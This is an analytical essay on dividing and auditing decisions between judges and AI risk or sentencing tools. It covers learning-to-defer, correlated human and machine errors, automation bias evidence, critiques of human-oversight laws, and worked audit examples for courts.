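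Suppose a tool decides which released defendants must report to a supervision officer before trial. For one type of case, the tool is wrong 12% of the time and a judge 8%, so having the judge decide 100 of these cases prevents 4 errors. The court has decided that 100 reviews justify the judge's time only if they prevent more than 2 errors, so the judge should decide these cases. If the judge's error rate were 11%, 100 reviews would prevent only 1 error, and the tool should decide the cases even though the judge would be slightly more accurate.

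The 8% has to be the judge's error rate for that type of case. Even if her average error rate over all cases is much higher, the tool should still hand over the cases she is good at.

Counting errors is enough only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose the tool's 12 errors are 10 people supervised needlessly and 2 left unsupervised who then missed court, while the judge's 8 errors are 2 of the first kind and 6 of the second. If a missed court date is three times as bad as needless supervision, the tool's errors add up to 10 + (3 × 2) = 16 units of harm and the judge's to 2 + (3 × 6) = 20. The tool should then decide these cases, although a simple error count would have sent them to the judge.

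A court might also choose among several reviewers. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) assigns each expert a separate fixed fee, plus a penalty if that expert is wrong. Routine cases could then go to a probation officer, because her fee is lower, and difficult ones to a judge.

### Learning who does better on which cases

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) called the task of estimating these quantities "learning to defer". Older systems handed over any case in which their prediction was uncertain, regardless of who received it. That can be a mistake. A program whose prediction about a rare kind of skin cancer is uncertain should still give its answer if the doctor is even worse at recognizing it.

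The method needs records of past cases that include the facts, the outcome and the human's decision. One part of the model predicts the outcome, and another chooses whether to pass the case to the human. Training penalizes errors by whichever of the two, model or human, decides the case, so the model learns which cases the human handles better.

Madras and colleagues tested this on the Broward County data, but with a second computer model in place of a judge. This simulated judge was also given data on whether the defendant had later reoffended violently, and was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary predictor. In one test, they made the simulated judge unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions for defendants of below-average age. It was then less accurate overall than the predictor, yet the best combination of the two did better than either. The system had learned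 to hand older defendants over to the simulated judge more often than younger ones. In another test, the simulated judge was strongly biased by race, and the system counteracted this by handing over the two racial groups at different rates.

These tests are good evidence that the method can find a human's weaknesses when they follow a simple pattern, but weak evidence about courts. The simulated judge's extra fact was part of the outcome the system had to predict, and no real judge has anything like it. Real bail data also have the selective labels problem, so a court doesn't know how often a judge is wrong about the people she jails. It would have to estimate the 8% in the example with the same uncertain methods researchers use to compare judges with algorithms.

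Machine uncertainty is easier to measure, but dividing cases also requires knowing whether a judge would do better. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that, for one type of model, about 20% of predictions on the COMPAS data were arbitrary, meaning they depended on which sample of the data the model was trained on. Those defendants' cases are obvious candidates for handing to a judge. But if their records contain little that predicts reoffending, a judge who reads the same records may do no better.

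### Groups with poor data

Systems that refer cases to a human when their predictions are uncertain may treat groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are poorly represented in the training data, which in criminal justice may include women and ethnic minorities. For example, an uncertainty threshold that doesn't take sex into account might still refer 10% of men's cases and 30% of women's.

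This helps the women if the judge is more accurate than the tool in their cases, and harms them if she is less accurate because she is inconsistent or biased against them. The full rule protects against that harm by comparing the judge's error rate with the tool's. But a court with too few women in its records to train a tool probably also has too few to measure how well its judges treat them.

Letting a model abstain can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups on the cases it still decides, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, developed a method that adjusts an existing score so that abstaining does not create a disparate impact. The method controls a statistical disparity, but it cannot show whether a court's judges should be deciding the cases the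 model leaves to them.

Sargeant and colleagues think that hiding uncertain predictions from judges could be unlawful in the United Kingdom. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage must be a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court could hardly call hiding predictions necessary if it could instead recalibrate the tool, or show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow. The researchers prefer the flag on legal grounds but accept that it may not improve decisions, because a judge might take the flag as a reason to distrust a favorable prediction and pass a harsher sentence.

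### Why the rule fails for sentence length

The rule needs error rates, and these need a right answer, which nobody can establish for a prison term.

A designer could use the average of past sentences as a substitute, but the choice of benchmark can determine whether the model or a judge decides the case. In the earlier example, a model that always gave the burglar 14 months was closer to the three judges' average of 12 than the judges themselves were. By that benchmark, it should never hand the case to a judge. If the right sentence is really 6 months, the model's error is 2 months larger than the judges' on average, so it should hand over the case unless the burden of a review outweighs a 2-month reduction in error.

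Using the average sentence as the standard would also count mercy as error. If the average is 12 months, a judge who gives a defendant 6 because he is caring for his dying mother would be 6 months off. After enough decisions like this, the system would rate judges as unreliable in cases that call for compassion and would send them fewer of those cases.

Bail decisions have a milder version of this problem, because what counts as an error depends partly on the values that Imai and colleagues had to assign to each outcome.

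A sentencing system can still hand cases to a human judge when its error rate is unknown. It could do so when the file lacks a legally relevant fact, or when repeated runs produce different sentences. Legislators could also require it to hand over every case in which prison is possible. Estimates of accuracy could not settle whether to impose that requirement, because it depends on who ought to judge.

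### Two checkers can miss the same errors

If splitting the cases does not work, a court can have both a judge and a machine examine every case. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes.

Suppose a judge is wrong in 15% of yes-or-no decisions and a machine in 10%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in only 15% × 10% = 1.5% of cases. In another 22%, they disagree, which shows that one of them is wrong, but someone has to work out which.

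Now suppose the judge sees the machine's answer first and accepts 70% of its errors. Then 7% of all cases go wrong without any warning, nearly five times as many. If she also rejects the machine's correct answers in another 4% of cases, the total error rate is 11%, compared with 10% for the machine alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of this kind of copying. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. On questions that the AI model got wrong, groups of three people working without help were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that saw three possible answers from the model, each with reasons, were right 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it) because the groups with help did better on questions the model got right.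 A court that monitored only overall accuracy would therefore not notice if its human checkers became worse at catching the machine's mistakes in this way. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the help caused the difference, but the pattern was similar with a second kind of help from a different model.

A human and a machine can make some of the same errors even if neither has seen the other's answer. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS with the majority view of 20 online participants for each of 1,000 Broward defendants.

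| Who was right | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS | 16.2% |
| Only the participants | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 12% of the time instead of 18.9%. Both relied heavily on age and the number of earlier offenses, so they failed together on people whose age and record were misleading. Models that combined the two predictions gained very little, although the table shows that someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 81% of the time. The defendants they disagreed about looked much like everyone else. Judges might have done better than these participants, particularly if they had met the defendants.

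Adding a second AI system may help less than adding a person. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors matched, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical errors). Two leading models scored 0.60 with each other, while humans and models scored 0.41. People therefore gave more useful second opinions, although they were no more accurate than the models.

Overlapping errors are a particular problem for someone who doesn't know how good the machine is. Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) proved that if human and machine errors tend to go in opposite directions, and the machine's predictions are known to have at least some minimum value, a cautious person can always gain by giving them some weight. The more the errors go in the same direction, the better the machine must be, or the worse the human, before a gain is certain. In data on forecasts by people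 and language models, the errors went in the same direction. Asking the models to concentrate on factors others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

### When a combination beats the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports standardized effect sizes, of which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). The loss was clearest for decisions, where people chose among fixed options.

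People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (−0.54). One team found both patterns in experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

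Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Later evidence is mixed on whether this has improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined newer experiments with generative AI and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (+0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, from 171 results). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with limited checking by the researchers, so some of the data may be wrong. The experiments also varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any particular court.

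Attempts to choose automatically between a person's answer and an AI's have gained little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of 0.4 percentage points over AI alone, partly because people were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases. Shi and colleagues found more such cases (12.7% for one model), but even their best selection methods did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

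These results suggest that a court with a good tool for predicting rearrest may lose accuracy by letting judges adjust its predictions, which fits the finding that most bail judges' overrides were no better than random. They are much less informative about choosing a sentence, where nobody can measure whether the judge or the AI is better. A more useful result for sentencing is that combinations did better in the 2026 analysis when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it favors giving the AI a narrow job, such as checking the guideline calculation, over asking it for a second opinion on the whole sentence.

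### Four ways to arrange the checking

Combined oversight means that humans check the AI system and AI checks the human decisions. Courts could arrange it in several ways.

| Design | What goes in | Who acts | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides first, then sees the AI's view | The case file and the judge's provisional sentence | The same judge, who keeps or changes her sentence | Overlooked facts and mistakes in calculating a range |
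| AI flags sentences that depart from similar cases | The proposed sentence and a database of past ones | The same judge, or a second judge | One judge's unusual severity or leniency |
| AI may only prompt a review that could reduce a sentence | Sentences already passed, with court and prison records | A prosecutor, defense lawyer or judge | Excessive sentences |
| Two AI systems and a human compare answers | The same file, given separately to each | Another human, if the answers differ | Errors that only one of them makes |

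If the judge decides before seeing the AI's output, the output can't anchor her decision. This order also gives courts evidence they usually lack of how much a system influences them. If a judge changed 30 of 100 provisional sentences after seeing the AI's output, and 28 of the changes were upward, the court could see this and ask why. The main risk is that the judge defends her first answer instead of reconsidering it. She also needs enough time to reconsider.

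Comparing a sentence with those in similar cases is meant to reduce noise. Liu proposes that AI flag decisions that depart from the usual pattern in ways that suggest bias, so that judges reconsider before sentencing. If most comparable burglars got between 6 and 14 months, a proposed 24 months would trigger a flag. But if judges in that county routinely add two months for Black burglars, each of those sentences could still fall within the usual range. To detect this, the database would have to compare groups as well as individuals. Flags can also push judges to conform when they may have an excellent reason to depart from the average, especially if their superiors see the flags.

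In a review that can only reduce sentences, the AI picks out cases and a human decides whether to shorten the sentence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are excessive and the AI flags 200, including 40 of the 50. The reviewer can correct those 40 after reading a fifth of the files, and a false alarm takes some of her time but doesn't keep anyone in prison longer. The other 10 people with excessive sentences get no review, and the court should check whether they belong disproportionately to one group. California law already allows this kind of review, with or without AI, according to *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026). A 2018 law lets district attorneys recommend lower sentences in past cases, and a 2023 law lets judges start a resentencing if the law has changed.

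When two AI systems and a human compare answers, accepting only unanimous answers is safer than a majority vote, because two models with overlapping errors could outvote a judge who was right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tested a simpler version, in which one human and one AI decide separately and a second human decides if they disagree. With the error rates of 15% and 10% used above, a second judge would see 22% of cases. If she too were wrong 15% of the time, her errors would affect 3.3% of all cases. Adding the 1.5% in which the first judge and the AI are both wrong gives a total error rate of 4.8%.

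On six real datasets, including one on criminal rearrest, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, a project page about skin cancer diagnosis, reports that people who received AI advice copied its mistakes and did worse than people and AI deciding separately. Criminal sentences are harder to compare than diagnoses because a court would have to decide whether 12 and 14 months count as agreement. Two checkers can also agree on a sentence that is too harsh.

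### Checking for racial bias in California

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 gives defendants a reason to compare sentences on a large scale. It rejects the approach of *McCleskey v. Kemp* and lets a defendant use statistics to argue that prosecutors charged him, or the court sentenced him, more severely than similar defendants of other races in the same county. A later law extended this to old convictions. The defendant must first present facts that indicate a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. He can then request data from the prosecution, and the court decides the claim at a hearing.

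Few defendants can afford a statistician. Komarla founded Redo.io, a free platform with about 95,000 prison records obtained under the state's public records law. A lawyer chooses a county, an offense and other criteria, such as earlier prison terms, to define a group of similar cases. Ordinary software then calculates the disparity, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes a report explaining the numbers to help the lawyer present them. Komarla did not use the language model for the calculations because earlier research had found that such models often get statistics wrong.

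In an invented example, 120 of 200 Black prisoners convicted of robbery in a county received extra time for using a gun, compared with 40 of 100 white prisoners. The rates are 60% and 40%, so Black prisoners were 1.5 times as likely to receive the extra time. The odds ratio is (120 × 60) / (80 × 40) = 2.25. Both numbers are correct, but a judge who thought the odds ratio meant Black prisoners were 2.25 times as likely to receive the extra time would overestimate the disparity. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size, but it easily could with the same percentages among only 20 Black and 10 white prisoners.

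The reports explain these points least well. Komarla had GPT-5-mini and people trained in statistics grade the same 30 reports from 0 to 1. The people's grades averaged 0.76 and the model's 0.71. Explanations of sample size scored only about 0.6 from the people and 0.5 from the model. A lawyer who relied on the text alone could present a fragile result with too much confidence.

The reports scored a perfect 1.00 for attributing disparities to systemic factors and not to any group's inherent criminality, but the prompt had told the model to do so, so the score shows that it followed instructions. The data cannot show why a disparity exists, and a prosecutor could reasonably object to a report whose explanation was decided in advance.

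The records also leave out everyone who did not go to prison. If judges in a county gave white defendants probation and sent similar Black defendants to prison, the disparity would not show up on the platform, because the white defendants would not be in the data. In the federal courts, the choice between probation and prison accounts for most of the racial gap among men.

The platform's speed also makes false findings of disparity more likely. Komarla estimates that it reduces weeks or months of work to an hour, and lawyers can quickly repeat the analysis with different definitions of a similar case. If a lawyer tries 20 definitions in a county with no real disparity, about one can be expected to look statistically significant by chance. Courts could require lawyers to disclose every comparison they ran.

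Komarla has not yet studied how lawyers use the reports, and statistical claims under the act are still rare. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had held a hearing and ruled on the merits of such a claim. Two failed because the courts rejected the expert's method and criticized the defense for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. The platform's search for similar cases could help find such people, but a lawyer would still have to read their files to show that the conduct was similar.

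## Making human supervision work

Dividing work between a judge and an AI system protects defendants only if the judge can tell when the system is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that people usually can't, and that laws requiring them to try may do harm. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasize human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test, before adopting a tool, whether its staff can supervise it.

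He argues that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and that the promise that they will makes officials and the public more willing to accept flawed algorithms. If both claims are true, a rule requiring human oversight can leave people worse off than no rule, because without the rule the agency might never have adopted the tool.

### Can people catch the errors?

Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions. Green points out that this is harder than making a prediction oneself. He cites studies in which people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and in which explanations increased their trust in wrong answers. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

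*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested how people respond to biased AI advice in hiring. In an online experiment, 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They had four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias.

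In the hiring study described in University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants favored whichever group the AI favored. The moderately biased recommendations were based on rates measured in real AI models. For high-status jobs with white and Black candidates, for example, about 84% favored white candidates. In the severely biased version, the AI recommended candidates of only one race, and participants still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. The article also cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review, so many applicants depend on that review to protect them.

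The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one, and a participant could sensibly have used its recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw only two biased sets, too few to notice much of a pattern. The experiment suggests that someone who reviews cases one at a time, as a judge does, is a poor safeguard against bias that is visible mainly across many cases. It does not show that people miss clear factual errors.

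Professionals may not do better. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests above fairness.

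Wrongful arrests show that people can also fail to catch factual errors. Facial recognition software compares a face, such as one from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns people who look similar. Most or all of them may be innocent, so a match should only start an investigation. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) documented eight wrongful arrests after police relied on a match. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), seven of the eight people were Black, and some officers called unconfirmed results a "100% match". In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer's wife had to supply the evidence that cleared him of an assault, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI.

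A second human check did not always help. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* explains that police sometimes went straight from a facial recognition match to a photo lineup. If the person the software matched looks more like the suspect than the others in the lineup do, a witness will probably pick that person. This choice does not independently confirm the match, because the software had already selected that face for its resemblance to the suspect's. Such lineups led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

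These arrests show that people who are free to reject an output, and have the means to check it, sometimes do neither. They are not enough to calculate an error rate. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that departments in 15 states gave the Post records of more than 1,000 investigations that used the software, and officers may have rightly discarded many false matches.

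### Why frequent overrides are not reassuring

Judges reject some bail recommendations far more often than participants in the hiring experiment rejected the AI's choices. Utah's judges, for example, did not approve the PSA's recommendations automatically, but they may have overridden the wrong ones.

Suppose a judge receives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. If she overrides 30 at random, she will on average correct 3 errors and reverse 27 correct recommendations, leaving 34 wrong decisions instead of 10. Angelova and her colleagues found that most bail judges' overrides were no better than random, which suggests that this danger is realistic.

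A score can also influence a judge who rejects the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge might reject a recommendation to jail the burglar but supervise him more strictly than she would have without the score, and anyone counting overrides would wrongly treat her decision as independent of it.

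Still, Green's first premise is too strong if it means human supervision never works. He himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a court should not assume its supervision works until someone has tested it.

### Does supervision make flawed tools acceptable?

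Good evidence supports part of the second premise. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people feel more comfortable with high-risk AI when a human is involved, even though there is limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks.

Supervision can also shift blame. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen the software. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in their position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

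Green sees the same problem in *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving decisions, then upheld the sentence because the score had not changed it. If a score may never change a sentence, he argues, there is no reason to use one. A score could perhaps influence a sentence without being the only basis for it. If the facts of a burglary support anything from 10 to 16 months, for example, the judge could use the score to choose within that range. But a defendant could then get a longer sentence because of the score.

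It is unclear how often the promise of supervision persuades officials to adopt a tool they would otherwise reject. Louisiana's legislature adopted its TIGER rule without requiring human review of the ratings.

The Louisiana rule also shows a weakness in Green's remedy, which is for agencies to justify each tool, test it together with the people who will use it, and then get public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required its city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. But elected lawmakers approved Louisiana's rule too. Testing seems a more reliable safeguard than a vote. For example, a trial of Smart Check led Amsterdam to stop the project.

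*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof et al., 2023) recommends defining what the human is supposed to do and learning from the regulation of railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Those lessons cover technology and organizations as well as the human operator. Courts similarly need to supervise individual cases, the AI system and the institution that uses it.

### Supervising a single case

A judge needs enough time to read the file and the freedom to disagree with the AI. Satterthwaite warns that judges may face reprisals for departing from the AI's recommendations. She also reports a concern that their written reasons may be reduced to explaining why they did not follow the AI. Courts should require reasons whether or not the judge follows the recommendation, because requiring them only for overrides makes it easier to follow the AI than to disagree with it.

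The judge and the defense also need the records behind the output so that they can catch errors, such as the system counting another man's conviction. Explanations of how the system works are less clearly useful. Some studies found that they increase trust in wrong answers, but the European Union report cites one in which simple explanations reduced overreliance on the system when tasks were difficult.

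The judge should record a provisional decision, with reasons, before seeing the AI's output. Green cites studies in which deciding first improved people's use of algorithms, and some radiologists already work this way. A hurried judge could enter a placeholder, so auditors should look for provisional decisions that are identical across cases or were entered within seconds. The safeguard also fails if the judge relied on a language model's summary of the case, because AI has already influenced her provisional decision.

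Finally, the defense should know if the court or police used AI, because it can hardly challenge a result it doesn't know about. According to the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. The authorities told fewer than 7% of defendants about the software.

Judges who issue warrants need the same information. Mitha Nandagopalan, an Innocence Project lawyer, says that officers who leave facial recognition out of a warrant application are hiding the unreliable step in their investigation (Daily Record, 2026). If a judge used a language model at sentencing, the defense should also see the instructions she gave it, because their wording can change the answer.

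### Supervising the system

Before adopting a tool, a court should test it on local records, then test how people use it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, then giving judges mock cases. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making* notes that experiments in real courts are difficult because failures can harm the people involved. Mock cases avoid this harm, though judges may behave differently when nobody's liberty is at stake.

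The court should also calculate error rates by race, sex and other relevant traits. This is hard in small counties because they have few cases. If 20 women get a high score and 8 are arrested again, the observed rearrest rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%. Several counties may have to combine their records to learn whether the tool works for women.

Monitoring has to continue after launch because populations, policing and the tools change. Staff who cannot recheck every case can check a sample. The European Union report warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect and may miss errors in unselected cases. It recommends representative samples, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is lower. A court could also hide the output in a small random share of cases to measure how much it influences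 judges. The Dane County trial did this in half of its cases.

The court should decide in advance what result would make it switch the tool off. Otherwise, people who have invested money or their reputations in the tool can decide that no result is bad enough. For example, the court might suspend a risk score if the actual rate of new arrests differed from the predicted rate by more than 10 percentage points in any category with at least 500 people. The PSA would have failed this test in New Mexico, where the rate of new arrests for the 867 defendants with a score of 5 was 14 points lower than in the original data.

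Judges must also be able to work without the tool, because otherwise the court cannot safely switch it off. Automation can weaken people's skills. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected in 2009, the pilots were poorly prepared to fly manually, and all 228 people on board died. Judges could avoid a similar loss of skill by regularly deciding some cases without AI.

### Why judges cannot supervise alone

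Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, institutions that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) considers judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases and concludes that oversight is too big a task for judges alone, though courts may be tempted to give it to the judges who use the system. Banks proposes a different way to involve judges, which she argues would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

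Her conclusion is convincing because much of the necessary evidence appears only across many cases. A judge sentencing the burglar can notice that his record is wrong, but cannot tell from his file whether the system makes more errors for Black defendants. Judges may also use their discretion so differently that similar defendants get different results.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes dedicated bodies to oversee a system's design and review its results. Such a body could include judges, statisticians and defense lawyers. The judge would still choose the burglar's sentence, while the body looked for patterns across thousands of sentences.

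The body would need to be independent of the vendor and of the officials who chose the tool. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed safeguards for this kind of oversight, including limited terms for auditors, collective decisions and the right to challenge the institution in court. The body should also be independent of the government, which could otherwise use statistics on overrides to pressure judges. One solution is to publish totals for each court and show individual results only to the judge concerned.

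Appeals are still necessary because an audit may not help a particular defendant in time. But Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or cannot afford to use it. A court should therefore tell defendants how to appeal, and it should correct the errors that its audits find.

Public reporting lets outsiders check whether courts do any of this. A court could publish the name and version of each tool, the decisions it affects, its error rates by group and every suspension. Many courts have not taken more basic steps, such as issuing guidelines. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which up to 44% of judicial staff had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines.

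The table gives the main cost of each measure and the people most likely to object.

| Measure | Main cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | 900 hours a year, if 3,000 cases each take 18 minutes longer | Managers who bought the tool to save time |
| Freedom to override | Less consistent decisions | Officials who want uniform results |
| Access to inputs | Staff to collect and check records | Vendors with trade secrets |
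| Provisional decision | Judges decide each case twice | Judges who want to keep early views private |
| Disclosure to the defense | Expert fees and longer hearings | Police, prosecutors and vendors |
| Local testing and results by group | Statisticians and a delayed launch | Vendors and counties with small budgets |
| Monitoring | Regular rechecking of files | Court managers |
| Condition for switching off | Keeping a working procedure without AI | Officials who promoted the tool |
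| Independent audit | Reviewers with access to confidential files | Judges worried about their independence |
| Appeal | More hearings and later final decisions | Prosecutors and some victims |
| Public reporting | Staff time and bad publicity | Agencies and judges with poor results |

### Measuring whether supervision works

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the AI, but it shows little about how well they supervise it. External auditors found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The system might have been right in nearly all of those cases, or the officers might have stopped thinking for themselves.

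Planted errors give more direct evidence. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans, then immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. A court could similarly add a made-up conviction to an AI-written case summary. It should use practice files so that the test doesn't put a real defendant at risk of jail. Some files should contain no errors, since a judge who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The tests take up judges' time, and some judges will resent them. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones.

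Auditors should check the quality of overrides as well as their number. They need to know what share of the AI's errors the judge corrected and how often she replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. At sentencing, they can measure this for facts and calculations but not for the length of the sentence.

In a hypothetical audit, two courts each use an AI system to calculate guideline ranges for 1,000 defendants. Judges in each court accept 950 ranges and override 50, a 95% agreement rate that matches VioGén's. Auditors recheck all 50 overrides and a random sample of 190 accepted ranges from each court. They multiply the number of errors in the sample by five to estimate the total among the 950.

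| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 20 | 45 |
| Overrides that introduced an error | 30 | 5 |
| Errors found in the sample of 190 | 16 | 1 |
| Estimated errors that judges missed | 80 | 5 |
| Estimated share of AI errors corrected | 20% | 90% |
| Estimated wrong ranges without human review | 100 | 50 |
| Estimated wrong ranges after human review | 110 | 10 |

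Human review works well in Court B and makes the results slightly worse in Court A. The numbers of missed errors are estimated from samples, and Court A's could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 125. Even at 50, its judges would have corrected only 20 of 70 errors, or 29%. They also introduced 10 more errors than they corrected, a figure that does not depend on the sample because the auditors checked every override.

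Appeals might not reveal the problem. Suppose 70 of Court A's 110 wrong ranges are too high, 12 of those defendants appeal and 9 win. The court could report only 9 successful appeals in 1,000 cases, even though 110 ranges were wrong. Defendants whose ranges were too low have no reason to appeal, and others may not know about the error or have a lawyer who can find it. Auditors should therefore compare the number of successful appeals with the errors they find in a random sample of cases.

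If each file takes an hour, checking 240 files in Court A would occupy one reviewer for about six weeks. Judges and prosecutors may oppose the audit because it could reopen finished cases. In the sample, 16 defendants have uncorrected errors in their cases, which suggests there are about 64 more among the 760 accepted cases nobody rechecked. Finding them would take another 760 hours. If the court doesn't look for them, some could stay in prison too long because of a mistake it has good reason to believe it made.
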